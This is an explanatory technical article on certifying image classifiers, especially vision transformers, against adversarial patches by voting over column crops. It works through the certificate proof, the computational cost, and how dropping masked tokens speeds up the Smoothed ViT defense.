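# The cost of certifying vision transformers against adversarial patches by voting over image crops

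## How does voting over crops certify a prediction?

A certified patch defense is an image classifier that comes with a proof that no small patch placed on a given image can change the predicted class. Some of these defenses get the proof by voting. They make many copies of the image, each with one region visible and the rest masked, classify every copy separately and return the class with the most votes. These copies are called crops, although the visible region keeps its original position and size. A small patch can appear in only some of the crops, so if the winning class leads by enough votes, no such patch can change the result. The drawback is the computation, because the network has to run once for every crop.

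In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) photographed a banana on a table, and a standard image classifier labelled it "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker next to the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. They made the sticker by pasting an arbitrary pattern into many different images at random positions, sizes and angles, and adjusting its pixels by gradient descent until it pushed the classifier towards "toaster" wherever it was placed. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know anything about the scene. A picture of a real toaster, pasted in the same way, worked far less well. Traffic signs are the usual worry, and *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) studies attacks that put plain black or white stickers at the same spot on every sign.

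*Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) defines what the attacker may do. The attacker knows the network and the defense completely, places a square of fixed size anywhere in the image, and sets the pixels inside it to any legal values, but cannot change the pixels outside it. A guarantee against the square also covers every smaller or irregular shape that fits inside it, because the attacker can leave some of the square's pixels unchanged.

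The first defenses were heuristics for finding and neutralising the patch. Local gradient smoothing dampens regions where pixel values change abruptly, as they tend to do inside a patch. Digital watermarking masks dense clusters of pixels to which the classifier's loss is unusually sensitive. Both did well against attackers who didn't account for them. Chiang and colleagues then optimised the patch against the smoothing or masking step as well as the classifier, placing it only in the corners of the image. Against patches of 42 by 42 pixels, accuracy on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes, fell from 78% to 14% for gradient smoothing and from 56% to 13% for watermarking. At 60 by 60 pixels, it was 3% and 5%.

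Testing against a known attack gives only an upper bound on accuracy under the best attack. Certificates give a lower bound. Each certificate proves that no patch of a stated size can change the prediction for one image, even if the patch comes from an attack that nobody has invented yet.

Chiang and colleagues also built the first certified defense against patches. For each possible patch position, they let every covered pixel take any value, computed layer by layer the interval in which each internal value of the network must then lie, and checked that the predicted class still scored highest in the worst case. The intervals are loose, and the method certified only 30.3% of images on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32 by 32 pixel images, against patches of 5 by 5 pixels. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proposed crop voting in the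 same year. Crop voting certified 57.6% of images on the same test and was the first of the two methods to produce results on ImageNet.

### Tokens and self-attention

Levine and Feizi used convolutional networks, the older standard for images. Later work mostly uses vision transformers instead, and what follows depends on how they process an image.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer. The network cuts the image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 14 rows of 14 squares, 196 in all. Researchers also call these squares "patches", but they are unrelated to adversarial patches. Each square holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a linear map turns into one vector, the token. The network adds a learned position code to each token, since otherwise it could not distinguish a square in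 the top left from one in the bottom right. One extra token, the class token, belongs to no square and collects the information the network uses for its answer.

The 197 tokens then go through a stack of identical layers, 12 of them in the common ViT-Base model. Each layer first mixes the tokens and then processes every token on its own with a small two-layer network. The mixing step is self-attention. From each token the layer computes three vectors, a query, a key and a value. It takes the inner product of a token's query with the keys of all tokens, scales the results and converts them into weights that add up to one, and gives the token the correspondingly weighted sum of all the values. Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020), in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, whose trained networks later serve as the starting point for crop voting, write it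 for all tokens at once as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values and d is the length of a query. ViT-Base does this 12 times in parallel in each layer, with d = 64. After the last layer, a linear map reads the predicted class off the class token.

A patch of 32 by 32 pixels overlaps four tokens if it lines up with the token grid and at most nine if it does not. Every token draws on every other token from the first layer on, so these few corrupted tokens can affect all the rest within a single layer. Crop voting keeps the damage local by separating the regions of the image before the network runs.

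### Crop voting as Levine and Feizi proposed it

The method derives from randomized smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and takes the most common prediction. An earlier defense by the same researchers kept a random scatter of pixels in each copy and masked the rest. On MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, it worked best when it kept 45 of the 784 pixels. There are about 4 × 10⁷³ such subsets, too many to try them all, so the defense had to sample, and its guarantee held only with high probability.

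Levine and Feizi saw that because a patch is contiguous, the visible pixels should be too. In their example, an image has 8 by 8 pixels, the patch covers 3 by 3, and four pixels are visible. The probability that at least one visible pixel falls on the patch is 0.46 if the four are scattered at random and 0.25 if they form a 2 by 2 block. There are also few enough possible blocks to classify every one, which removes the randomness and makes the guarantee exact. The method is therefore called derandomized smoothing, and most papers discuss crop voting under that name. The same papers call a crop an "ablation" or a "band".

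The variant that became standard uses column crops. A column crop keeps a strip of the image b pixels wide and as tall as the image, and masks everything else. The strip may start at any pixel column and wraps around from the right edge to the left, so an image w pixels wide has exactly w column crops, and each pixel column is visible in exactly b of them. Levine and Feizi, who write s for the width where later papers write b, also tried block crops, which are squares of b by b pixels that may start at any pixel. In their validation runs with 5 by 5 patches, the best column setting certified 58.1% of CIFAR-10 images and the best block setting 56.1%. On MNIST, the figures were 53.2% and 44.0%.

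The classifier is trained on crops too, because it has to learn to recognise objects from a thin strip. In the original scheme, it votes for every class whose score passes a threshold, so a crop may yield several votes or none. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) instead gives each crop one vote, for its top class. The certificate works either way, because it only requires that one crop cannot change any class's count by more than one.

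### Why the lead must exceed 2Δ

How many crops can one patch touch? Say the patch is m pixels wide and covers the pixel columns from i to i + m − 1. A crop that starts at column x covers x to x + b − 1. The two overlap if the crop starts no later than the patch's last column and ends no earlier than its first, that is, if

i − b + 1 ≤ x ≤ i + m − 1.

There are m + b − 1 whole numbers in that range. Where the range runs over the edge of the image, the crops wrap around and the count stays the same. The vertical position of the patch makes no difference, because the strips are as tall as the image. So wherever the attacker puts the patch, it touches

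Δ = m + b − 1

crops. For block crops the same count applies in both directions, which gives Δ = (m + b − 1)².

Now take an image on which class A wins with n(A) votes, and let B be any other class with n(B) votes. An attacker adds a patch. Every crop that the patch does not touch is identical, pixel for pixel, to what it was before, and the network returns the same class for it. Only the Δ touched crops can change. In the worst case all of them had voted for A, so A keeps at least n(A) − Δ votes. And in the worst case all of them now vote for B, so B has at most n(B) + Δ. After the attack, A's lead over B is therefore at least

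(n(A) − Δ) − (n(B) + Δ) = n(A) − n(B) − 2Δ.

If a patch can switch the votes of at most Δ crops, it can reduce the lead of the winning class A over the runner-up B by at most 2Δ, because each switched crop can remove a vote from A and add one to B. So if A led by more than 2Δ votes, it still beats B. It also beats every other class, since none of them started with more votes than B, and the prediction stands.

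A patch could turn a lead of exactly 2Δ into a tie. Levine and Feizi break ties by a fixed order of the classes, so they can certify such an image when that order puts the winner first. Salman and colleagues require a strictly larger lead.

An image 224 pixels wide has 224 column crops. With a crop width of b = 19 and a patch side of m = 32, a patch touches Δ = 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 of them, so the winning class must lead by more than 100 votes. If the vote is 170 to 54, the lead is 116 and the worst patch can only change the result to 120 to 104, so the prediction is certified. If the vote is 150 to 74, the lead is 76 and the worst case is 100 to 124, so the prediction is not certified. When only two classes get votes, the winner needs at least 163 of the 224, or 73%. The winner can need fewer when votes are spread over many classes. For example, 105 votes are enough if no other class has more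 than four.

The proof assumes nothing about the network except that it always gives the same output for the same crop, so it holds for transformers and convolutional networks alike. This is why researchers could later swap in a different classifier and keep the same guarantee. The proof also makes no assumption about how the attacker finds the patch.

The rule is cautious, however, and a vote of 150 to 74 can fail it even when no successful patch exists. Each crop that switches from the winner to the runner-up narrows the lead of 76 by two, so 38 switches give a tie and 39 overturn the result, at 111 to 113. A single patch would have to cause those 39 switches among the 50 crops it touches, although each crop shows a different slice of it. The rule depends only on the vote totals, not on which crops cast which votes. Levine and Feizi themselves credit a later defense, PatchGuard, with a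 tighter certificate.

The argument also works when nobody knows whether an incoming photograph already carries a patch, because it is symmetric between the clean image and the attacked one. If the vote on the incoming photograph leads by more than 2Δ, the clean version, which differs from it only inside one patch, would have received the same class. However, an attack can remove the certificate without changing the prediction. For example, an attack on the image with 170 votes can cut its lead to 16, which is too small to certify. For the certificate to survive any attack, the original lead would have to exceed 4Δ, which is 200 votes out of 224.

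Khanal, Faid and Narayan (2025) object in *Filtered-ViT* that the guarantee covers only one corrupted region, while real attackers and faulty imaging equipment can corrupt several at once. Two 32-pixel patches set well apart from left to right can touch 100 crops, so the same proof would require a lead of more than 200, which is again 4Δ. Few images will have a lead that large. Two patches stacked one above the other touch only 50 crops, because each crop is a full-height strip. Khanal and colleagues add a filter before the vote, but the accuracies they report for several patches come from running one known attack and are not certified. The proof also does not cover an attacker who changes the whole image slightly, since such a change touches every crop.

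### Clean accuracy, certified accuracy and the usual patch sizes

A defense's clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that it classifies correctly. Its certified accuracy is the share that it both classifies correctly and certifies at the stated patch size, so it can never be higher than clean accuracy. Certified accuracy has to require correctness separately because a certificate doesn't guarantee that the prediction is right. A classifier that gave every image the same label would hold a certificate on all of them.

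On ImageNet, Levine and Feizi reported 44.6% clean and 13.9% certified accuracy for patches of 42 by 42 pixels, using crops 25 pixels wide. Later papers, including those by Salman and colleagues and by Chen, Li and colleagues (*Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer*, 2022), report certified accuracy for patches that cover 1%, 2% and 3% of the pixels. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, these patches are squares with sides of 23, 32 and 39 pixels. The table lists what the rule requires at each patch size with crops 19 pixels wide, and the certified accuracy that Salman and colleagues obtained with ViT-Base.

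| Patch side (share of pixels) | Crops touched, Δ | Lead needed | Certified accuracy, ViT-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 pixels (1%) | 41 | more than 82 | 43.8% |
| 32 pixels (2%) | 50 | more than 100 | 38.3% |
| 39 pixels (3%) | 57 | more than 114 | 34.3% |

The image with 170 votes to 54 holds a certificate at all three sizes, the one with 150 to 74 at none.

The defense had a clean accuracy of 69.3%, compared with 81.8% for the same network used normally. At the 2% patch size, on 31% of images, the vote is right but its lead is too small to certify. An attacker could flip the vote on some of these images but not others, and the certificate does not distinguish between them.

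Wider crops show the classifier more of the object, but more of them overlap the patch. At b = 37, a 32-pixel patch touches 68 crops, so the winning class must lead by more than 136 votes. In the experiments of Salman and colleagues, certified accuracy still hardly changed, at 38.2%, while clean accuracy rose to 73.2%. The classifier evidently got enough additional crops right to make up for the larger lead required. This result does not hold in general, since Levine and Feizi had found a much steeper trade-off on the small images of CIFAR-10.

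Certifying a prediction adds almost nothing to the running time. The interval method of Chiang and colleagues needs a separate calculation for every position of the patch, and a 32-pixel patch has 193 × 193 = 37,249 positions in a 224-pixel image. Crop voting covers all of them with a single number, Δ. After the votes determine the prediction, the defense subtracts the runner-up's count from the winner's and compares the result with 2Δ to get the certificate. Levine and Feizi therefore list one set of times for both evaluation and certification. The running time comes from collecting the votes, which takes one run of the network for each of the 224 crops.

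## Why does one prediction take hundreds of transformer passes?

An ordinary classifier runs once per image, but crop voting runs once per column crop, and there is one crop for each pixel of the image's width. One prediction therefore takes 32 passes on CIFAR-10 and 224 on ImageNet. With block crops, an ImageNet prediction would take 224 × 224 = 50,176 passes.

Only prediction requires the extra passes. During training, Salman and colleagues use one randomly placed crop of each image per epoch, so a training step takes no more passes than usual.

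They also give running times for an A100, a data-centre GPU (the type of processor that usually runs neural networks). ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, classifies 1,024 images in 0.67 seconds when it runs once per image. It takes 149.5 seconds, 223 times as long, when it votes over all column crops. Wide ResNet-101-2, a larger network, takes 3.1 and 694.5 seconds, a ratio of 224.

Salman and colleagues probably timed one batch and multiplied to get the listed times. If so, the ratio of 224 follows from the number of crops and doesn't independently confirm it. For variants that classify only every fifth or every tenth crop, the listed times are exactly a fifth and a tenth of the full time, or 138.90 and 69.45 seconds for the larger network. But taking every fifth or tenth of 224 crops gives 45 or 23 crops, slightly more than an exact fifth or tenth, so separately measured times should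 have been about 139.5 and 71.3 seconds.

Levine and Feizi's timings are a better test. On 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, their method took 30.8 seconds with 32 column crops per image and 851 seconds with 1,024 block crops, so 32 times as many passes took 28 times as long. On MNIST, with a much smaller network, 28 times as many passes took only 7 times as long, presumably because fixed overhead made up more of the total. For networks of a realistic size, running time seems to grow almost in proportion to the number of passes.

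### Sampling the crops at random

Randomized smoothing needs far more passes than this. Levine and Feizi say their earlier defense, which kept a random scatter of pixels, needed 10,000 to 100,000 passes for one CIFAR-10 image. Randomized smoothing needs so many because it estimates each class's share of the votes from a sample. The error of the estimate shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many passes.

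In their experiments with sampling, Levine and Feizi used 1,000 random copies to pick the likely winner and another 10,000 to put a lower bound on its share of the votes, with 95% confidence. The bound therefore has up to a 5% chance of overstating the winner's share, which could make the certificate false.

They also tried sampling column crops, although a CIFAR-10 image has only 32 of them. The sampled version certified at most 50.4% of the validation images against 5 by 5 patches. Classifying each of the 32 crops once and giving each one vote certified 57.4%, using about 1/340 of the passes. Part of the difference is estimation error, since the sampled version has to use the lowest plausible value for the winner's share. It also treats every vote the winner did not get as a vote for a single rival, so the winner needs more than half the votes plus the share that a patch can touch. An exact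 count uses the runner-up's actual number of votes instead.

In 2021, Lin, Sheikholeslami and colleagues returned to random selection in *Certified robustness against adversarial patch attacks via randomized cropping*. Their defense crops random regions of the image, classifies each one and takes a majority vote. It does particularly well when the patch is transformed in realistic ways, for example when a camera photographs a printed sticker at an angle. They report higher certified accuracy and faster inference than earlier defenses on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But Salman and colleagues describe its performance as similar to that of Levine and Feizi's method, although with better guarantees against transformed patches. This kind of defense can save time by using fewer random crops than there are column crops, but it still needs one pass for each crop.

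### What one pass costs

For a vision transformer, the cost of a pass depends on the number of tokens. Suppose a layer receives N tokens, each a vector of d numbers. Here d is the length of a whole token, which is 768 in ViT-Base, and not the 64 numbers of a query in one of the 12 parallel attention computations. Nearly all the arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and multiplying one token by a d by d matrix takes d² multiplications. The steps of the layer then cost:

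| Step | Multiplications |
|---|---|
| Compute queries, keys and values | 3Nd² |
| Take the inner product of every query with every key | N²d |
| Form the weighted sums of the values | N²d |
| Combine the results of the parallel attention computations | Nd² |
| Run the two-layer network on each token (inner width 4d) | 8Nd² |
| Total | 12Nd² + 2N²d |

The N² term comes from self-attention, in which every token interacts with every other. At this image size, it adds little computation. With N = 196 and d = 768, it accounts for 59 million multiplications, about 4% of the total, while the linear term accounts for 1,387 million. The two terms become equal only at N = 6d = 4,608 tokens, which would take an image of nearly 1,100 by 1,100 pixels. Salman and colleagues give the same two terms without the constants and argue that the linear one dominates because d is larger than N. Including the constants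 strengthens their argument, because the linear term is then about 24 times the quadratic one instead of about four times.

The compute needed for a pass is therefore almost proportional to the number of tokens. Halving the tokens from 196 to 98 reduces the compute to 49% of the original.

Cropping an image does not reduce the computation in a standard transformer. The model turns a fully masked square into a token just as it does a visible one, so a crop with 19 visible pixel columns still has 196 tokens and takes as much computation as the whole image. The 12 layers of ViT-Base take about 17.4 billion multiplications per pass, or 3.9 trillion for all 224 crops. Each pixel column is visible in only 19 of the crops, so together they contain 19 images' worth of visible pixels. More than nine tenths of the area that the network processes is therefore masked, and token dropping aims to reduce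 this waste.

### Why neighbouring crops cannot share their results

A transformer can't reuse most of its work from one crop to the next, even though two neighbouring crops share 18 of their 19 pixel columns.

Reusing computation between neighboring crops is difficult, partly because shifting a crop by one pixel usually changes every visible token before the first layer. If a crop covers pixel columns 0 to 18, the 16-pixel squares at the left edge are fully visible and those next to them show three pixel columns. The next crop covers columns 1 to 19, so these squares now show 15 and 4 columns. A visible token stays the same only if its square lies entirely inside both crops, which happens in three of every 16 one-pixel shifts.

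Self-attention then prevents the crops from sharing most of the remaining computation. When one token changes, its contribution to every weighted sum changes, and so do the weights of all the other tokens, because the weights have to add up to one. After the first attention step, each token depends on everything visible in its crop, so the same square has a different token in each of the two crops. The rest of the first layer and all 11 later layers work on these different tokens, so the crops could share at most the queries, keys and values of the first layer, which account for about 2% of a pass.

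The defense would lose the certificate if it ignored this small difference and reused the neighbouring crop's tokens. Those tokens depend on a pixel column that the current crop masks, so a patch in that column could change the vote of a crop it doesn't overlap. If the defense passed tokens from crop to crop across the image, a single patch could influence every vote, and Δ would no longer limit how many votes it could change.

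Convolutional networks with small receptive fields can avoid this problem. A feature's receptive field is the part of the image that can influence it. A convolution typically computes each feature from a 3 by 3 neighbourhood in the layer below, so after two layers a feature depends on 5 by 5 pixels. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023) note in *PATCHCURE* that a vision transformer's receptive field can cover the entire image in every layer. The receptive field also grows large in a deep convolutional network, which is why ResNet-50 needs 224 passes too.

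*Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Metzen and Yatsura, 2021) describes BagCert, a network that keeps its receptive field small by replacing most 3 by 3 convolutions with 1 by 1 convolutions, which process each position separately. One pass over the unmasked image gives a grid of votes, each of which depends on a small region. Where two regions overlap, the network computes their shared features once and uses them for both votes. The counting argument for crops of width r also applies to votes that each depend on a region r pixels wide. If neighbouring votes are one pixel apart, a patch m pixels wide can affect m + r − 1 of them in each direction.

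BagCert certified 10,000 CIFAR-10 images in 43 seconds on one GPU, with 86% clean and 60% certified accuracy against 5 by 5 patches. At the speeds Levine and Feizi measured, 10,000 images would take 62 seconds with column crops and 28 minutes with block crops, although the GPUs may not be comparable. The gain over column crops is small because a CIFAR-10 image has only 32 of them. But BagCert is about 40 times faster than block crops, which, like its own regions, are small in both directions.

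Getting all the votes from one pass also helps with training. Metzen and Yatsura train the network directly on the margin of the vote. If each vote needed its own crop, every training step would require the full set of passes. They also use a tighter test than requiring a lead of 2Δ. For each possible patch position, they give all the votes the patch could affect to the rival class and check whether the original winner still leads. On the same network, this typically certifies about three percentage points more images without further passes.

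A small receptive field limits how much of the object each vote can use. Xiang and colleagues cite PatchGuard, which relies on small receptive fields and has a clean accuracy of 54.6% on ImageNet, while ordinary ResNet-50 and ViT-Base models exceed 80%. Crop voting also limits each vote to part of the image, but Salman and colleagues still reached 69.3% using full-height strips and a transformer. Reusing features in a transformer would require restricting its attention to a neighbourhood, which changes the network itself.

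### Waiting time and throughput

The 224 passes are independent, so a GPU can run many of them at the same time. Processing a single image leaves much of a large GPU idle, and the image's crops can use that capacity. Latency, the time a user waits for one answer, may therefore grow by much less than a factor of 224.

Running the crops in parallel does not reduce the number of multiplications, though. When images arrive continuously, the GPU has no idle capacity, so each crop takes up room that another image could have used. Throughput, the number of images classified per second, then falls by the same factor by which the multiplications increase. Xiang and colleagues measure efficiency by throughput, and the times that Salman and colleagues report for batches of 1,024 images also measure throughput.

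Adding more GPUs also shortens the evaluation without reducing the total computation. Levine and Feizi evaluated 1,000 ImageNet images in 622 seconds, or 0.62 seconds per image, but they used four GPUs, so each image took 2.49 seconds of GPU time. A single GPU would have taken about four times as long to do the same computation.

Salman and colleagues timed an undefended ViT-Base on a GPU at 0.95 seconds for 1,024 images, or about 1,080 images per second. With 224 full passes per image, the rate would fall to 4.8 per second. Processing 30 camera frames per second would take less than 3% of that GPU's capacity without the defense, but would require seven such GPUs with it.

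## How much time does dropping the masked tokens save?

Most of the 196 tokens in a 19-pixel column crop represent squares with no visible pixel. Smoothed ViT, a defense by Salman and colleagues, removes these tokens before the first layer. ViT-Base then takes 31.5 seconds to classify 1,024 images by voting over all 224 crops of each. An undefended ViT-Base classifies the same images in 0.95 seconds, with one pass over each full image. Voting without dropping tokens would take 224 such passes per image, or about 213 seconds in total. Dropping the masked tokens therefore makes the defense nearly seven times faster, but it's still about 33 times slower than the undefended network.

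### Which tokens the network keeps

For each crop, the modified transformer does the following:

1. It cuts the masked image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, turns each square into a token and adds the code for its position.
2. It discards every token whose square is fully masked.
3. It runs the remaining tokens and the class token through the layers as usual and reads off the crop's vote.

The network has to add the position codes before it drops the masked squares. If it dropped them first and numbered the rest from one, a strip from the right edge of the image would get the same codes as a strip from the left edge.

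A token stays if any pixel of its square is visible. For example, a 19-pixel strip that starts at pixel column 40 ends at column 58. It overlaps the token columns that cover pixels 32 to 47 and 48 to 63, so the network keeps 2 × 14 = 28 tokens. If the strip starts at pixel column 46, it ends at column 64 and reaches a third token column, so the network keeps 42. The masked pixels inside these squares are set to zero. Levine and Feizi had added colour channels to distinguish masked pixels from black ones, but Salman and colleagues got the same results without them.

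The opposite rule, dropping a token if any part of its square should be deleted, would not work for strips this narrow. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) uses that rule in its study of how to delete part of an image from a classifier's input. A 19-pixel strip fully covers a token column from only 4 of every 16 starting positions. From the other 12, the rule would leave the network with no image tokens.

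Token dropping doesn't affect the certificate. The crop's position alone determines which tokens the network drops, and an attacker can't control that position. The remaining tokens contain only visible pixels and zeros, so a patch outside the strip still can't change the crop's vote, and Δ stays the same.

### Why accuracy barely changes

Dropping the tokens of fully masked squares removes no information that could help classify the image. All pixels in these squares are zero, so the linear map turns every such square into the same vector, and the position code adds only the square's location.

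Dropping the masked tokens slightly changes the network's output. These tokens normally receive some of the attention weight, and without them the visible tokens share all of it. The two versions of the network can therefore disagree on individual crops. Salman and colleagues compared the accuracy of both versions on single crops, for several sizes of transformer on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and found no substantial difference.

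Vision transformers also work well with missing squares without being trained to. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) reports that a ViT-Base model still reached 37% accuracy with a random 90% of the image blacked out. Keeping only a 19-pixel strip hides slightly more of the image, about 92%, but the visible part is contiguous.

Jain and colleagues compared dropping tokens with blacking out pixels in ViT-Small, a network with 22 million parameters, again without special training. Dropping tokens disturbed the predictions less, but the transformer did much better than ResNet-50 even with blacked-out pixels. ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle or a jigsaw puzzle when some squares of the image were blacked out, apparently because the network responded to the pattern of the mask.

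### Why an ordinary convolutional network cannot do the same

A transformer layer accepts any number of tokens, and each token carries its own position code, so the layer can process tokens whose neighbours are missing. A convolution needs a value at every position it covers, so one cannot leave a "hole" in the image, as Jain and colleagues put it. A convolutional network has to fill the masked area with zeros or another colour and compute features for it too. This is why the ResNets in Salman and colleagues' experiments take the same time for crops 19, 25 and 37 pixels wide.

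Convolutional networks can also avoid computing on masked pixels. *Designing BERT for Convolutional Networks* (2023) pre-trains them on partly masked images using sparse convolutions, which compute features only at unmasked positions. Because a column crop is a rectangle, one could also cut it out and run a convolutional network on the narrow strip alone. That network would need training on such strips and would have no information about where in the image each one came from. Salman and colleagues compare their transformers only with ResNets run the standard way, on the full-size masked image, so their speed-ups may not hold against convolutional networks that skip the masked pixels.

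Skipping masked squares also speeds up transformers outside certified defenses. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021) describes a pre-training method in which the main network processes only the visible quarter of an image's squares, making training at least three times faster.

### Counting the remaining tokens

For an image h pixels high and w pixels wide, with tokens of p by p pixels and strips b pixels wide, Salman and colleagues put the number of remaining tokens at hb/p². Using the two terms of the layer cost from the previous section, they write the cost of one crop as

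O((hb/p²)² d + (hb/p²) d²),

where O(·) means that the formula leaves out constant factors. Compared with a full pass, the first term, for attention, shrinks by a factor of w²/b² and the second by w/b. The second term dominates, so the formula suggests a saving of about 224/19 ≈ 12.

The real saving is little more than half what hb/p² predicts, because the formula counts only the visible area. For a 19-pixel strip it gives 16.6 tokens, but the strip always overlaps at least two token columns, so the network never keeps fewer than 28. The formula is still correct as stated, up to a constant factor, but it gives too low an estimate of running time.

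The exact average follows from the same counting argument as Δ, with a token column in place of the patch. A token column is p pixels wide, so it is at least partly visible in p + b − 1 crops, and the network processes each of its tokens that many times. In a plain pass, it processes every token once. If the cost is proportional to the number of tokens, voting over all the crops therefore costs as much as

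b + p − 1

plain passes. For b = 19 and p = 16, this is 34. Spread over 224 crops, it comes to an average of (h/p)(b + p − 1)/p = 14 × 34/16 = 29.75 tokens per crop, or about 30 of the 196.

The count of 34 is calculated, not measured. It leaves out the attention term, which shrinks faster than the number of tokens and would lower the count to about 33. It also leaves out the class token, which must be included with every crop and adds about one pass.

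The value of b + p − 1 does not depend on the width of the image, because a wider image has more crops but a plain pass over it takes more compute in the same proportion. Very narrow strips save little. Even certifying with strips one pixel wide would take as much compute as 16 plain passes, because the network has to process whole tokens however few of their pixels are visible.

For block crops, the same count applies in both directions and gives (b + p − 1)² plain passes, or 90² = 8,100 for blocks of 75 by 75 pixels. Salman and colleagues found that dropping tokens sped up ViT-Small by a factor of 4.85 at this block size, but voting over all the blocks is still far too slow for practical use.

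### How the measured times compare

The measured 31.5 seconds is about as long as 33 plain passes take, close to the calculated 34. At this speed, the GPU classifies about 32 images per second with the defense, so one GPU instead of seven can just keep up with a camera recording 30 frames per second.

Salman and colleagues averaged their timings over 50 trials and left out the time to load the images and move them to the GPU. If the GPU makes the crops, loading takes the same time with or without the defense. The defense would therefore slow a system that spends much of its time on loading by less than a factor of 33.

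Crops keep different numbers of tokens, but a GPU works most efficiently on batches whose items are all the same size. The code of Jain and colleagues handles unequal items by adding dummy tokens, which the attention step ignores. Padding every 19-pixel crop to 42 tokens this way would raise the total computation from the equivalent of 34 plain passes to 48. This padding is easy to avoid by processing the same crop position for a whole batch of images. For a single image, the 196 crops with 28 tokens can go in one batch and the 28 crops with 42 tokens in another.

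Salman and colleagues paired each transformer with a ResNet of similar or larger size. The table shows certified accuracy for 32-pixel patches and times for 1,024 images, both with 19-pixel crops.

| Network (millions of parameters) | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time | Speed-up over the paired ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (12) | 50.6% | 19.8% | 39.8 s | |
| ViT-Tiny (5) | 52.3% | 22.9% | 6.8 s | 5.9 |
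| ResNet-50 (26) | 51.5% | 18.3% | 149.5 s | |
| ViT-Small (22) | 63.5% | 31.6% | 14.0 s | 10.7 |
| Wide ResNet-101-2 (126) | 61.4% | 28.1% | 694.5 s | |
| ViT-Base (86) | 69.3% | 38.3% | 31.5 s | 22.0 |

ViT-Base with token dropping is even 1.26 times faster than ResNet-18, which has about a seventh of its parameters.

The speed-ups grow with the size of the network because the larger transformers are faster than their paired ResNets even without any defense. ViT-Small takes 0.4 seconds for a plain pass over 1,024 images, 1.7 times as fast as ResNet-50, and ViT-Base is 3.3 times as fast as Wide ResNet-101-2. Dividing the speed-ups by these ratios leaves a factor of about 6.4 for ViT-Small and 6.8 for ViT-Base, close to the calculated saving from token dropping, which is 224/34 ≈ 6.6 for both.

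### What the transformer adds in accuracy

Replacing the ResNet with a transformer also improves accuracy. In the middle pair of the table, clean accuracy rises by 12 percentage points and certified accuracy by 13. Some of the gain in clean accuracy exists without the defense, since undefended ViT-Small is 3.8 points more accurate than undefended ResNet-50. The defense also lowers ViT-Small's clean accuracy by less, about 16 points compared with 25 for ResNet-50. In the smallest pair, however, both networks lose between 19 and 20 points.

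The comparison at 19 pixels is also somewhat unfair to the ResNets. Salman and colleagues trained and tested ResNet-50 and ViT-Small on strips from 1 to 67 pixels wide. ResNet-50 did best at 37 pixels, with a certified accuracy of 27%, up from 18% at 19 pixels. ViT-Small gained only 1.3 points at its best width. When each network uses its best width, ViT-Small's lead shrinks from 13 points to about 6.

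This fits an experiment in which Jain and colleagues retrained both kinds of network on images with half of the squares removed. The ResNet became much less sensitive to missing squares, while the transformer hardly changed because it already handled them well. Crop voting trains the classifier on crops anyway, so a ResNet can make up part of its disadvantage, but this training doesn't make it any faster.

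### How wide the strips should be

Voting takes the equivalent of b + p − 1 plain passes, so each extra pixel of crop width adds one plain pass. Salman and colleagues tested how much accuracy the extra width adds. They trained the networks on 19-pixel strips and used wider strips only for the vote, so the same trained network works for every width. The table shows their results for ViT-Base, again with 32-pixel patches and 1,024 images, next to the calculated number of plain passes.

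| Crop width b | Average tokens kept | Plain passes (calculated) | Time (measured) | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 pixels | 29.75 | 34 | 31.5 s | 69.3% | 38.3% |
| 25 pixels | 35 | 40 | 31.5 s | 71.1% | 38.8% |
| 37 pixels | 45.5 | 52 | 58.7 s | 73.2% | 38.2% |

Going from 19 to 37 pixels improves clean accuracy but increases the measured time by 86%, while the calculated amount of computation rises by only 53%. The measured times look odd, since they are the same at 19 and 25 pixels and then almost double at 37. For ViT-Small, the time rises from 14.0 seconds at 19 pixels to 20.6 seconds at 25, and is the same at 37.

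Salman and colleagues probably timed a single crop position for each setting and multiplied by 224. A 25-pixel strip overlaps two token columns from half of its starting positions and three from the other half. A 37-pixel strip overlaps three from most positions and four from a quarter of them. If every crop had two, three or four token columns, the full set would take as long as 32, 48 or 64 plain passes, respectively. The measured times equal 33, 33 and 62 plain passes for ViT-Base and 35, 51 and 52 for ViT-Small, each close to one of those three values. If so, ViT-Base would really need about 38 seconds at 25 pixels and 49 seconds at 37 pixels, where the listed time is 58.7 seconds.

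A width of 25 pixels looks like the best compromise for ViT-Base. It gives higher clean and certified accuracy than 19 pixels at all three standard patch sizes, but needs about six more plain passes. Researchers still often use 19 pixels. For example, *MRCert* (2026) adopts that width from Salman and colleagues for the crop-voting defense in its experiments.

Wider strips can lower certified accuracy. In the smaller transformers, going from 19 to 37 pixels lowers it by about one point, from 22.9% to 21.7% for ViT-Tiny and from 31.6% to 30.7% for ViT-Small. On CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues confirmed the steep trade-off that Levine and Feizi had found. The best width was 4 of the 32 pixels, and wider strips did much worse.

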